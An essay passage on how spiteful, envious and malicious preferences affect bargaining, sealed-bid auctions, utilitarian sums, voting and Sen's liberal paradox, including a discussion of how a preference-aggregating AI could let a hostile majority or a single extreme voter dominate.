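Removal works when h = 0.5. Bruno would have got two thirds by bargaining freely, but he would rather take half than see the talks fail. When h = 2, he walks out, so the arbitrator's attempt to protect Anna from an unfair deal leaves her with nothing instead of the sixth she would have got by bargaining freely.

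| Arbitrator's treatment | Share proposed for Bruno if h = 0.5 | Share proposed for Bruno if h = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Count in full (λ = 1) | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Discount by half (λ = 0.5) | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Remove (λ = 0) | 0.50 | 0.50, which he refuses |

Even a very hostile party can accept a proposal that discounts his hostility. When only Bruno is hostile, he accepts the arbitrator's proposal if λ is at least (h − 1)/(2h). At h = 2 this minimum is a quarter, which gives Bruno two thirds and Anna one third. The minimum approaches a half as h rises but never reaches it, so Bruno will always accept if the arbitrator discounts his hostility by half. Anna does best if the arbitrator uses the smallest λ that Bruno will accept, but finding it requires a good estimate of h.

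If both parties put a weight above 1 on the other's loss, no proposal will satisfy them both. An arbitrator with the power to bind them could still impose an even split. Each would then have more money than if the talks had failed, but would still prefer that they had failed. The arbitrator would have helped both parties if we count only their own welfare, but harmed both if we count their all-in preferences.

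Less power than this may be enough. Suppose a court can fine Bruno a quarter of a unit for refusing. If the court keeps the fine, he accepts an even split as long as h is no more than 1.5. If the court gives the money to Anna, he accepts it up to h = 3, because refusing would then also make her richer.

Hostile preferences can therefore be removed from a negotiated settlement only if the hostility is mild or the result can be enforced. Levine's most spiteful type has a weight of 0.9, just within the limit, but his model allowed no weight above 1, so relying on that number in a divorce would be risky.

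### Bargaining by alternating offers

In 1982 Ariel Rubinstein modelled how the parties reach their agreement, which Nash's solution leaves out. In his model they take turns. Anna proposes a split, and Bruno either accepts it or refuses and makes his own proposal in the next round, and so on without limit. Both lose from delay because anything they get one round later is worth only a fraction δ of what it is worth now.

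Suppose both are selfish, and let x be the share the proposer gets. If Bruno refuses, he becomes the proposer in the next round and gets x, which is worth δx to him now. Anna must therefore offer him δx and keeps the rest, so x = 1 − δx, which gives x = 1/(1 + δ). With δ = 0.9, Anna gets 52.6 per cent and Bruno 47.4 per cent, and they agree at once. As they become more patient, the advantage of going first shrinks and the split approaches equality.

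Adding the simple model's spite changes this result much as it changed Nash's. With h = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, Bruno gets 64.9 per cent even though Anna proposes first, and as δ approaches 1 his share approaches the two thirds of the Nash solution. In *Bargaining Game with Altruistic and Spiteful Preferences*, Feng, Tan and colleagues (2020) likewise find that a player's share rises with their own spite and falls with the opponent's, using a richer model where a player's attitude also depends on how the opponent seems to be treating them.

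They also find that a more positive attitude towards the opponent increases a player's share if that player is by nature the more altruistic of the two, and reduces it otherwise. This makes sense if the attitude works like the parameter r in Levine's formula, which pulls each player's weight towards the opponent's. An altruist who responds strongly to a spiteful opponent becomes less generous, and so gets more.

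Other models of hostility lead to quite different predictions. Guha (2016), in *Malice in the Rubinstein bargaining game*, gives a malicious player a payoff κ in every round in which the other player gets nothing. Suppose the pie is worth 100 and Bruno gets 4 units of satisfaction from each round that leaves Anna empty-handed. With δ = 0.9, waiting forever would be worth 40 to him (4 + 3.6 + 3.24 and so on), and Anna has to offer him 68.4 to get his agreement now. Any payoff above half a unit per round of deadlock is enough to give Bruno the larger share, even though he goes second.

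Kohler (2012), in *Envy can promote more equal division in alternating-offer bargaining*, uses Fehr and Schmidt's envy instead. The effects are much smaller, because an envious player minds the other player's share only when it is larger than her own. If the two are equally patient, the first proposer always keeps at least half. Envy can still increase inequality. If Anna has an envy weight of 1 and Bruno has none, she gets 54.8 per cent instead of 52.6. She never feels envy, because she has the larger share, but Bruno knows that envy would make her refuse a low counter-offer.

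The table gives Bruno's share when Anna proposes first and δ = 0.9. The envy weight is 1, the hostility weight is 0.5, and κ is 4 per cent of the pie.

| Type of preference | Bruno's share if only he has it | Bruno's share if both have it |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 47.4% | 47.4% |
| Envy | 49.8% | 48.7% |
| Spite | 64.9% | 49.1% |
| Malice in each round of deadlock | 68.4% | 49.5% |

In all three models, hostility on one side helps that side, and equal hostility on both sides brings the split closer to even. When both players are hostile, the proposer can end up with less than half in Guha's model of malice, if the respondent is malicious enough compared with the proposer. For example, a proposer who gets 2 units from each round of deadlock settles for 30.5 when facing a respondent who gets 6. In Kohler's model of envy, the proposer can't get less than half if the players are equally patient,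 because envy, unlike malice, disappears at an even split.

The models also differ on whether patience can prevent agreement. Envious players always reach an agreement, however patient they are, and so do spiteful players whose weights multiply to less than 1, but malicious players may never agree if they are patient enough. Two players who each get 4 units from every round of deadlock could expect 40 each from waiting forever. That totals 80, so a pie worth 100 can be split in a way that both prefer to waiting. If δ rises to 0.95, waiting is worth 80 to each of them, or 160 in total, and no split of the pie can give both as much. In the version published two years later, Guha stresses this limit on patience and contrasts it with spite, where the hostile payoff falls as the other player's share rises.

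That contrast doesn't identify the cause, though. Guha's working paper includes a variant in which the malicious payoff also falls as the other player's share rises, and agreement still requires a limit on patience. Patience favours deadlock because malicious players get satisfaction from every round of it, while the pie pays out only once. If they were dividing a lasting income, agreement would also pay out every round, and patience would no longer favour deadlock. The prediction of endless deadlock therefore fits a dispute over a lump sum between people who enjoy each month that the other goes without, but not one between people who care only about the final division.

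Guha (2019), in *Malice and patience in Rubinstein bargaining*, finds that very malicious and patient players never agree, even when they know that outsiders will take the pie, or that it will vanish, after a certain date. If the pie is lost, the other player doesn't get it either, so the deadline isn't much of a threat. Adding a fine for failing to agree makes some of these players settle, but only at the deadline, and infinitely patient players hold out against any feasible one-off fine.

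In all these models, Anna can bargain only with Bruno. Montero (2005) studies bargaining in which players compete for partners, and there the most altruistic player can earn the most if the players are patient enough. A spiteful player needs a larger share before agreeing, so others have reason to choose a different partner. The altruistic player's advantage shrinks as patience increases further, and for perfectly patient players neither altruism nor spite affects what they earn. Bruno's two thirds therefore depends on Anna needing his agreement in particular, as she would if they owned a house together.

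### When nobody knows how hostile the other side is

So far, Anna has known Bruno's hostility weight, and they have reached a deal at once whenever one was possible. In practice, she would have to guess the weight.

Suppose Anna can make a single final offer to Bruno on how to split 100. She thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that he has h = 0.5 and a 90 per cent chance that he is selfish. If she offers him a third, either type accepts and she keeps 67. If she offers him next to nothing, the selfish type accepts and the hostile type refuses, so she expects to keep about 90 on average. She therefore makes the low offer, and the talks break down one time in ten, even though offering a third would have prevented this.

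If the chance of hostility were 40 per cent, the low offer would bring Anna only 60 on average, so she would offer a third. In this example, she makes the low offer only when she thinks the chance that Bruno is hostile is below one third. Rare hostility therefore causes more breakdowns than common hostility. Selfish people also gain from common hostility, because Anna can't tell them apart from hostile people and makes both the same offer.

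With more than one round, private information can cause delay instead of breakdown. Bruno cannot prove he is hostile by saying so, because a selfish Bruno would say the same. But he can show it by refusing an offer that a selfish man would accept. Suppose Anna opens by offering 31 out of 100, and Bruno expects her to offer a third of the total in the next round, when it will be worth only 90. A selfish Bruno takes the 31, because a third of 90 is only 30. A hostile Bruno with h = 0.5 refuses, because 31 is below his minimum. Anna then offers a third of the 90 and he accepts, but they have lost a tenth of the original value through the delay.

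Kohler applies this reasoning to envy in *Incomplete Information about Social Preferences Explains Equal Division and Delay in Bargaining*. In that model, the buyer knows how envious he is but the seller does not. They may agree on an equal division immediately or only after a delay, since an envious buyer has to accept a loss to prove that he is envious. In *Rubinstein Bargaining with Other-Regarding Preferences*, Leroch finds that parties with negative regard for each other take longer to agree, reach less equal outcomes, and are more likely to harm each other when they can. Guha and Kohler found more equal shares between players who are equally hostile, but in their models the only way to hurt the other side is to withhold agreement.

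An arbitrator has the same difficulty as Anna. If the arbitrator counts hostility in full, a selfish Bruno who pretends to have h = 0.5 gets two thirds instead of half. He might also send a delegate who really is hostile. If the arbitrator disregards hostility, Bruno has much less reason to do either, because the proposal is an even split whatever he claims. He can still gain by convincing the arbitrator that his h is above 1 and that he will walk out unless he gets more.

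### Why spiteful bidders defeat the usual predictions about auctions

Sealed-bid auctions show what goes wrong when a model leaves out hostility. Economists have precise predictions for selfish bidders, and even a small amount of spite changes those predictions.

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A selfish bidder can't do better than bid what the item is worth to them. Their bid decides whether they win but not what they pay, so bidding higher would only add wins where they pay more than the item is worth to them.

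A spiteful bidder also cares about what the winner pays. Sharma and Sandholm, in *Asymmetric Spite in Auctions*, give an example with two bidders, here called Bruno and Anna, who value an item at 5 and 10 and each have a spite weight of 0.1. If both bid their values, Anna wins, pays 5 and profits by 5, which gives Bruno a utility of −0.5. If Bruno bids 8 instead, Anna still wins but pays 8 and profits by 2, which raises his utility to −0.2.

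In this example he knows Anna's value, so he can raise the price safely. If he didn't know it, a higher bid might win him the item at a loss. It would still make sense for him to bid at least a little above his value, because whenever Anna wins, she pays the increase. He loses money only if her bid falls in the narrow gap between his value and his bid, and then the loss is small.

Suppose the item is worth 50 to Bruno, his h is 0.5, and Anna is selfish, with a value equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Bruno's best bid is then about 67.

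| Bruno's bid | His expected profit | Anna's expected profit | His expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 6.25 |
| 67 | 11.1 | 5.6 | 8.3 |

Overbidding lowers his expected profit by 1.4 units and hers by about 7. He would still bid 33 if the item were worth nothing to him. An observer who assumed that bidders are selfish would greatly overestimate how much he wants the item.

In a first-price auction, where the winner pays their own bid, selfish bidders bid less than their values. With two bidders and evenly spread values, each bids half their value. Spite pushes bids up towards the true values, reaching 60 per cent of value if both bidders have a spite weight of 0.5. Brandt, Sandholm and Shoham, in *Spiteful Bidding in Sealed-Bid Auctions*, describe such bidders as becoming "more truthful" as they become more spiteful.

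According to a standard result in auction theory, first-price and second-price auctions bring the seller the same average revenue if bidders are selfish and alike. Brandt and colleagues show that second-price auctions bring in more if bidders are even slightly spiteful but still care a little about their own profit. Revenue is equal again only if bidders are entirely malicious. With two selfish bidders whose values lie between 0 and 100, each format raises about 33 on average. If both bidders have a spite weight of 0.5, the first-price auction raises 40 and the second-price auction 50. A seller who ignored spite would think that the choice of format didn't matter.

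Brandt and colleagues also found that when bidders know each other's values, revenue falls in second-price auctions and rises in first-price ones.

Their results assume that all bidders are equally spiteful. Sharma and Sandholm let the spite weights differ and find that each bidder's behaviour then depends on the other's spite as well as their own. In a second-price auction, Bruno's best bid for an item he values at 50 is 67 if Anna is selfish but 62.5 if she is as spiteful as he is, because she then overbids too and he would pay more if he won. They also find that the item can go to the bidder who values it less. In their first-price example, Anna values the item at 90 and has a spite weight of 0.1, while Bruno values it at 70 and has a weight of 0.7. She bids 46 and he bids 53, so he wins.

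They report that unequal spite can also change which auction format raises more. With spite weights of 0.3 and 0.1, the second-price auction still raises more, at 42 against 37 for the first-price auction. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, they calculate that the first-price auction raises 63 and the second-price auction 49.

The reversal is less secure than it looks from the figures. Under the bidding rule in the first-price example, Anna never bids above 51, whatever the item is worth to her, so Bruno pays 2 more than he needs to when he bids 53. The rule is therefore not an equilibrium when spite is unequal. In the revenue formula behind the 63, the more spiteful bidder's chance of winning can also exceed 1. If we cap that chance at 1 and keep the same bids, the 63 falls to about 50, and a similar correction lowers the 49 to about 46. The wrong bidder can still win, since Bruno could beat a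 bid of 46 without going above 51. But the case for preferring first-price auctions when spite is very unequal needs a better calculation.

A first-price auction resembles a negotiation when both bidders know each other's values. If those values are 5 and 10 and neither bidder is spiteful, any price between 5 and 10 could be an equilibrium. Sharma and Sandholm find that the range narrows to between about 5.5 and 9.5 when each bidder has a spite weight of 0.1. Spite reduces the room for agreement, as it did when Anna and Bruno were dividing a pie.

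Overbidding also exposes a bidder to revenge. If Bruno bids 9 for an item he values at 5, Anna can lower her own bid to 8.9 and make him buy it at a loss of 3.9. She gives up only the profit of 1 she would have made by winning. *Spite and Reciprocity in Auctions* models this kind of response and reports experiments broadly consistent with it.

Sellers may be able to exploit spite further. *Optimal Auctions for Spiteful Bidders* (Tang and Sandholm, 2012) derives the auction that earns the seller the most revenue, which sometimes subsidizes the losing bidders when someone else gets the item.

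Much of the "spite" in these models may be rivalry. Brandt and colleagues mention closed markets, where a competitor's loss today is likely to bring a firm gains later, and Sharma and Sandholm cite spectrum auctions, where telephone companies bid for the right to use radio frequencies. A company that drives up a rival's costs to win customers from it has no hostile preference in the sense used here. The difference hardly matters for predicting bids, since the same formula covers both, but it matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to remove the preference. A firm's interest in its own future profits is part of its own payoff and would remain if λ were set to zero.

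## What happens when hostile preferences are added up or put to a vote

In a bargain, Anna can refuse a deal, so the most she can lose from Bruno's hostility is what she would have gained from the deal. She loses this protection when a government adds up everyone's utilities or counts votes, because the result binds her whether or not she agrees. The number of other people who dislike her also starts to matter.

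### Harsanyi's theorem and the choice it leaves open

The main argument for adding up utilities is Harsanyi's 1955 theorem that society must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, use an example about fruit to explain where the sum comes from. Suppose Anna likes apples, Bruno likes strawberries, and both like coconut least. In one lottery, a coin toss decides whether both get the fruit they like or both get coconut. In another, the coin decides which of them gets the fruit they like while the other gets coconut. Each person has the same chances in both lotteries and so is indifferent between them. If society must be indifferent whenever everybody is, the two lotteries are equally good. If coconut for both counts as zero, the value of pleasing both must equal the value of pleasing Anna alone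 plus the value of pleasing Bruno alone.

This reasoning assumes that neither cares what the other gets. An envious Bruno would prefer the first lottery, because Anna never does better than he does in it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk also point out that Harsanyi's proof relied on an unstated assumption, roughly that any outcome for one person can occur alongside any outcome for another. That assumption is reasonable for fruit but not for all-in preferences. If what Bruno most wants includes Anna having nothing, they can't both get what they most want.

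Other proofs don't use the assumption, but they don't always determine the weights. If Anna and Bruno both have h = 1, for example, their utilities always add up to zero, so an equally weighted sum ranks every outcome the same.

Harsanyi's theorem can take either people's own welfare or their all-in preferences as its input. Harsanyi stated its premises in terms of what each person prefers, while Gustafsson and Kowalczyk follow the philosopher John Broome in stating them in terms of what is better for each person. Harsanyi wanted to exclude hostile preferences for moral reasons, but the theorem doesn't require excluding them.

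In the 1955 version, some people's utilities could have a negative weight. A stronger premise rules this out: an option is better if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else. But if the utilities include hostile preferences, a positive weight on everyone's utility doesn't guarantee a positive weight on everyone's welfare.

### How mild dislikes add up

Suppose each person's utility is their own welfare minus λ times their hostility towards each other person, multiplied by that person's welfare. If we add up these utilities and collect every term that contains Anna's welfare, we get

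weight on Anna's welfare = 1 − λ × (total hostility towards Anna)

The 1 comes from Anna's own utility, and everyone who dislikes her subtracts a little from it.

Suppose that in a town of 200 people, 150 have a hostility weight of 0.01 towards Anna, and there are no other hostile preferences. None of the 150 would give up more than a hundredth of a unit of welfare to take a whole unit from her. But their weights add up to 1.5, so if their hostility counts in full, the weight on Anna's welfare is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The sum then rises whenever she loses welfare, even if nobody else gains any.

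Now suppose the town considers a policy that would take 100 units from Anna and cost the other residents 40 units between them.

| Treatment | Weight on Anna's welfare | Effect of the policy on the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Count in full (λ = 1) | −0.5 | +10 |
| Discount by a third (λ = 2/3) | 0 | −40 |
| Discount by half (λ = 0.5) | 0.25 | −65 |
| Remove (λ = 0) | 1 | −140 |

If the town counts hostility in full, it adopts a policy that makes Anna much poorer and everyone else slightly poorer. Her weight is positive only if λ is below two thirds. But a positive weight doesn't protect her much. At λ = 0.6, her weight is 0.1, so the town would still take 100 units from her to give the others 11.

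The discount needed also depends on the size of the town. If 750,000 people each have a hostile weight of 0.01 towards Anna, the total is 7,500, and λ has to be below 1/7,500. Halving Bruno's hostility was always enough to get his agreement to a deal in a two-person bargain, but no fixed discount is safe when utilities are added up, because enough mild dislikes can outweigh Anna's own interests at any λ above zero. A procedure could instead cap the total hostility it counts against any one person. If the cap were 0.1, Anna's weight would never fall below 0.9, however many people disliked her.

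Far fewer people are needed if their hostility is stronger. Six people who each put a weight of 0.2 on Anna's losses, a level some players in the money-burning experiments reached, would make the total weight on her welfare negative. The experiments don't show whether six people would all choose the same target, though a rich person would be a likely target.

Goodwill has the opposite effect. If 150 people each cared about Anna with a weight of 0.01, her welfare would count two and a half times. Adding up all-in preferences therefore makes people's claims depend on how popular they are.

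Harsanyi's separate argument about an imaginary impartial observer leads to the same result. As Weymark describes it in *Harsanyi, John C. (1920–2000)*, the observer has an equal chance of being anyone in society, "complete with their tastes, values, and objective circumstances". In the town of 200 residents, the observer has a 75 per cent chance of being someone who dislikes Anna and a 0.5 per cent chance of being Anna. The observer's expected utility is the sum of everyone's utilities divided by 200, so the observer would also favour the policy.

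The economist Amartya Sen objected that the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem need not be proportional to welfare. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain, utility might instead rise more slowly as a person becomes better off, for example as the square root of welfare. Adding up utilities would then normally give priority to the badly off. But if the 150 resent Anna's utility on this new scale, its weight is still −0.5, so the sum rises more with each unit of welfare she loses the poorer she is. Taking 9 units from her when she has 25 lowers her utility by 1 and raises the sum by 0.5. When she has 9, taking only 5 has the same effect.

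### When the dislike is mutual

If Anna and Bruno have the same h, their utilities add up to (1 − h) × (a + b). Each person's hostility reduces the weight on the other by the same amount, so as long as h is below 1, the group ranks outcomes by a + b and makes the same choices as it would without hostility. The same is true of a larger group if the total hostility towards each member is equal and below 1.

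A large group can easily exceed this limit. If everyone in the town puts the same hostile weight on the welfare of each of the 199 others, those weights add up to more than 1 once each is just over 0.005. The sum of everyone's utility is then highest when everyone has as little as possible. This assumes that hostility adds up across targets, so that a person who would pay a little to hurt one neighbour would pay 199 times as much to hurt them all. If people resent only the average welfare of others, the limit applies to the single weight on that average, which can be as high as 1.

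Hostility does the most damage when many people dislike the same few. Suppose the town splits into groups of 150 and 50, and everyone puts the same hostile weight of 0.01 on each person on the other side. Each member of the larger group has 50 enemies, so their welfare counts for 0.5 in the sum (1 − 50 × 0.01). Each member of the smaller group has 150 enemies, so theirs counts for −0.5 (1 − 150 × 0.01). Destroying one unit of a minority member's welfare would then raise the sum, even if a majority member lost nearly a unit as a result.

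Anna and Bruno might instead resent each other's utility. If Bruno's weight is h and Anna's is k, solving the two equations and adding the results gives

sum of utilities = [(1 − k) × b + (1 − h) × a] / (1 − h × k)

If h × k is below 1, the denominator is positive and the ranking is the same as when they resent each other's payoffs.

With three people, it can matter whether they resent each other's utility or only each other's payoffs. Suppose Bruno resents Anna's utility with a weight of 0.5, Carla resents Bruno's with a weight of 0.5, and Anna resents nobody. Anna's gains make Bruno less happy, which makes Carla happier. Anna's payoff then has a weight of 0.75 in the sum of the three utilities, compared with 0.5 if Carla resented only Bruno's payoff.

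### How the choice of scale changes a hostile person's influence

All of these sums scale each person's utility so that one unit of their own welfare counts as 1. The theory of choice under risk does not require this scale. Doubling every number in Bruno's utility function does not change his preferences, but it doubles his influence on the sum.

One common remedy, the zero–one rule, rescales each person's utility so that their worst outcome is 0 and their best is 1. Suppose Anna and Bruno have 100 units to divide and can waste some of them. Anna is selfish, so her utility ranges from 0 to 100. With h = 0.5, Bruno's ranges from −50, when Anna gets everything, to 100, when he does. The rule therefore divides his utility by 150 and hers by 100.

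| Scale | Weight on a unit for Bruno | Weight on a unit for Anna |
|---|---|---|
| One unit of own welfare counts as 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Zero–one rule | 1/150 | 1/150 |

In this example, the zero–one rule cancels the hostility completely, whatever the value of h. Bruno cares about more things than a selfish man does, so each of them counts for less, including his own share. The rule still cancels the hostility if Anna is hostile too, as long as the product of their weights is below 1.

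The zero–one rule does little for Anna in the town of 200, though. If everyone's welfare can vary separately between 0 and 100, the utility of each of the 150 has a range of 101 instead of 100. After rescaling, the weight on Anna's welfare moves only from −0.5 to about −0.49. The rule limits the effect of strong hostility, so that even someone with h = 50 subtracts less than one person's weight from Anna, but it barely reduces the combined effect of many people with mild hostility.

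### A hostile majority

Voting ignores how strongly people feel. Cederborg (2025), in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, considers an AI system that acts on the wishes of billions of people and follows the Condorcet criterion, which selects any option that would beat every other option in a head-to-head vote. Suppose 51 per cent of people agree about everything and think it would be "sort of nice" if the AI hurt the other 49 per cent as much as possible. Hurting the minority as much as possible then wins every vote by 51 to 49. Applying the criterion to lotteries over outcomes, a proposal Cederborg attributes to Scott Garrabrant, does not change the result.

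The example is valid, and it doesn't require the majority to agree about everything. Suppose the 51 per cent disagree about tax, religion and public spending, but each of them would prefer any given outcome with the harm added. Then every outcome that spares the minority loses by 51 to 49 to an otherwise identical outcome that includes the harm, so no outcome that spares the minority can beat all others. But if the majority disagrees about enough other matters, there may be no outcome that beats all others. The criterion then doesn't apply, and a particular voting rule might still choose an outcome that spares the minority.

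Adding up utilities would protect a minority from faint hostility. If 51 people in a group of 100 each have a hostility weight of 0.001 towards each of the other 49, the welfare of each person in the minority still has a weight of about 0.95 in the total, instead of 1. In a vote, the same faint hostility decides the outcome.

If the majority loses nothing by harming the minority, a partial discount on hostile preferences doesn't change the vote, because a voter who prefers something very slightly will still vote for it. If λ is zero, the majority is indifferent and the minority can vote the harm down. A partial discount can change the vote only when the majority also loses something. Suppose taking 100 units from each of the 49 makes each majority member lose 1 unit. At full weight, the harm is worth 4.9 units to each majority member (0.001 × 49 × 100), so they vote for it. They vote against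 it once λ is below about 0.2.

Cederborg accepts that the example doesn't carry over to ordinary politics, where persecuting nearly half the population is costly and dangerous. A majority that barely cared wouldn't risk a civil war over it. But if an AI were powerful enough to remove that risk, the majority would lose its reason for restraint. Settling disputes at random would mean the majority was no longer certain to win, but in negotiated aggregation it can give power to those who threaten the most harm.

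A selfish majority could also take everything the minority owns, but it would have no reason to keep hurting people who had nothing left to take.

### One person with a single acceptable outcome

Cederborg's other example involves variance normalisation, which Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord propose in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. It rescales everyone's utilities to have the same variance across the possible options, with the aim of giving every person, or every moral theory, an equal say.

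Cederborg imagines Bob, who gives one option the highest possible utility and all others the lowest. Nearly all of his utilities are the same, so they have very little variance, and rescaling them to the same variance as everyone else's enormously widens the gap between his favourite and the rest. Cederborg claims that Bob would outvote billions of people, even if they thought his favourite was the worst option.

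With N equally weighted options, Bob's favourite is about √N standard deviations above the other options after rescaling. For an ordinary person whose utilities are evenly spread, the best option is about 3.5 standard deviations above the worst. Bob therefore outvotes about √N/3.5 people, even if his favourite is the worst option for all of them.

| Number of options | Ordinary people Bob can outvote |
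|---|---|
| 100 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 28 |
| 1,000,000 | 288 |
| 770 billion billion | 8 billion |

The problem would arise for an AI choosing among every possible future, but not for a committee choosing among ten plans. The options Cederborg considers include designs for a successor AI that would give each person's representative anywhere from 0 to 10²⁰ votes. Varying the votes of just two representatives would allow about 10⁴⁰ designs.

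However, the result depends on how the procedure weights the options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues weight each option by how likely it seemed before any evidence came in, rather than counting all options equally. If Bob's favourite has weight p, the gap for him is about 1/√p, so he can outvote 8 billion ordinary people only if p is below about 1.3 × 10⁻²¹. A weight that small is plausible if his favourite is one exact design for the whole world. But if the options form a continuum and his favourite has a weight of exactly zero, his variance is zero and the method has to divide by zero. They make an exception for a theory that ranks all options equally, but it doesn't cover Bob, who prefers one option to the rest, so his scale is undefined.

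The example also assumes that ordinary people see many outcomes as nearly as bad as Bob's favourite. If that outcome were far worse for them than any other, their utilities would have a downward spike as large as his upward one, and two of them could outvote him. Cederborg replies that small changes to a terrible world leave it almost as terrible, so ordinary people always have many options close to the worst. This seems right for most disasters. So the example holds if the procedure distinguishes outcomes finely enough and gives each outcome a tiny but positive weight.

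Bob's power comes from being extremely particular, so he would have just as much if he weren't hostile and his only acceptable outcome were a world full of identical blue vases. Setting λ to zero would not fix this. The zero–one rule would, because it would make the gap between his best and worst outcomes the same as everyone else's.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject the zero–one rule because it gives too much influence to anyone who sorts nearly all options into two classes, as some hostile people may do. Suppose half the options hurt Anna, half don't, and Bruno cares about nothing else. Under the zero–one rule, his stake in any choice that affects her is 1. For an ordinary person with evenly spread utilities, the average difference between two random options is a third, so Bruno outweighs about three such people. Under variance normalisation, he outweighs about 1.7 of them. Variance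 normalisation is therefore better at restraining this common type of hater, though it gives enormous power to a very rare type.

*Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that every non-dictatorial normalisation that respects the Pareto principle is vulnerable to lying. Under variance normalisation, for example, a mildly hostile person could gain influence by claiming that only one outcome was acceptable.

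### When everyone prefers less

Even the Pareto principle, which looks safer than adding or voting because it applies only when everyone agrees, can favor destroying goods if it uses all-in preferences. Suppose Anna and Bruno each have h = 1.2, and they can either have 1 unit each or nothing. With 1 unit each, both have a utility of 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. With nothing, both have a utility of zero. Both prefer to have nothing, so the principle implies that destroying both units is better.

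If the principle uses own welfare, it ranks the outcome with 1 unit each higher. Discounting hostility also produces this ranking if λ is below about 0.83, because each person's discounted hostility is then below 1. Levine's model doesn't allow two people to be this hostile, but in a large group much weaker hostility can lead to the same result. In the town of 200, everyone would prefer that nobody had anything if each person's hostility toward each of the others had a weight just over 0.005.

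Preferences about other people's affairs can also bring the Pareto principle into conflict with individual rights. Sen's *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) gives an example with two men, often called the prude and the lewd, and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Either the prude reads the book, the lewd does, or nobody does.

| Person | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
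| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

The prude would rather read the book himself than let the lewd be corrupted by it. The lewd would rather see the prude read it than enjoy it himself. Suppose each man has the right to decide whether he himself reads it:

- The choice between the prude reading it and nobody reading it is up to the prude, so nobody reading it ranks higher.
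- The choice between the lewd reading it and nobody reading it is up to the lewd, so the lewd reading it ranks higher.
- Both men prefer the prude reading it to the lewd reading it, so by the Pareto principle the prude reading it ranks higher.

These rankings form a circle, so whichever outcome society chooses, another ranks above it. Sen proved that no procedure that accepts every possible set of preferences can both respect the Pareto principle and give each of at least two people the final say over one pair of options. Lecture slides with the same title, *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (2009), state an even weaker condition, in which each person's preference need prevail in only one direction.

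The prude may think he is protecting the lewd, so he isn't hostile, but hostile preferences lead to the same paradox. Suppose Anna and Bruno can each drink a glass of wine at home, worth 1 unit to the drinker, and both have h = 1.2. Each prefers to drink their own glass whether or not the other drinks. If each has the right to decide, both drink, even though both would prefer that neither did.

### Giving up the right or ignoring the preference

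Allan Gibbard answered in *A Pareto-Consistent Libertarian Claim* (1974) that people would sometimes waive their rights. If the prude refuses to read the book, the lewd will use his right to read it, which is the prude's worst outcome. The prude therefore does better to give up his right and read it himself. This breaks the circle and keeps the Pareto principle. But if Anna and Bruno apply the same reasoning to their wine, both waive their right to drink it, and the hostile preferences decide the outcome.

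In *Liberal Values and Independence* (1975), Julian Blau focused on people he called meddlesome, who care more about someone else's private choice than about their own. This sometimes shows in how they rank the outcomes. The prude, for example, most wants nobody to read the book, but he would rather read it himself than have the lewd read it, so he minds the lewd's reading more than his own. Blau showed that with two people, the paradox arises only if both are meddlesome. In the wine example, Anna and Bruno are meddlesome when h is above 1. Blau proposed that rights should lapse when both people are meddlesome, but that rule also leaves Anna and Bruno without their wine.

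The alternative is to keep the rights and ignore the meddling preferences. In *The impossibility of a Paretian republican*, Christian List counts restricting the preferences a procedure must handle as one of the standard ways out of Sen's paradox. If λ is zero, both people drink their wine. Similarly, if the men's preferences about each other's reading don't count, the lewd man reads the book and the prude doesn't. Sen later suggested that people who respect each other's rights might want their own meddling preferences left out, even though they still have them. This would work for a prude who had some respect for other people's privacy, but not for a spiteful Bruno.

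The two people could also sign a contract in which the prude agrees to read the book and the lewd agrees not to. But each would be tempted to cheat, so somebody would have to watch what they did at home.

### Does ignoring a preference violate the Pareto principle?

The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell raised a more general objection in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* (2001). They argued that any method that gives weight to something other than well-being will sometimes reject a policy that everybody prefers. They define well-being broadly enough to include anything a person cares about, so a method that excludes hostile preferences counts as giving weight to something other than well-being.

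Their proof starts with a method that gives weight to something besides well-being. There must be two policies that everybody likes equally but that this method ranks differently. If the lower-ranked policy is improved by adding a tiny amount of some good that everybody wants, everybody will prefer it. But if the amount is small enough and the method's rankings don't jump, the method will still rank that policy lower.

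The conclusion applies to fewer cases of hostile preferences than it might seem. Suppose only Bruno is hostile, with h = 0.5. Anna cares only about her own welfare, so any change they both prefer must make her better off. It must also raise Bruno's own welfare by more than half of her gain, or he would oppose it. Since the change increases the welfare of both, a procedure that ignores his hostility will also rank it as an improvement. The same is true in the town of 200, because a change can't have unanimous support unless Anna wants it.

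If both are hostile, we can write the total of their own welfare in terms of their all-in utilities:

a + b = [(1 + k) × Bruno's utility + (1 + h) × Anna's utility] / (1 − h × k)

When h × k is below 1, both utilities have a positive weight, so any change that both people prefer also raises their total own welfare, and adding up own welfare never conflicts with unanimity. When h × k is above 1, the weights are negative and the two conflict, as they did when Anna and Bruno both preferred to have nothing.

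A conflict can also arise when h is below 1 if Bruno resents only some of Anna's advantages. Suppose he resents her money, with h = 0.5, but not her health. A policy takes 100 units of money from her, gives her better health worth 101 units to her, and costs him 40 units. She gains 1 unit overall. He gains 10, because her loss of money gives him 50 units of satisfaction. Both prefer the policy, but their total own welfare falls by 39, so a procedure that ignored his resentment would reject it. Kaplow and Shavell's objection works here, although Bruno's preference is only partly like the hostile preferences in the other examples, since he doesn't mind Anna being better off overall.

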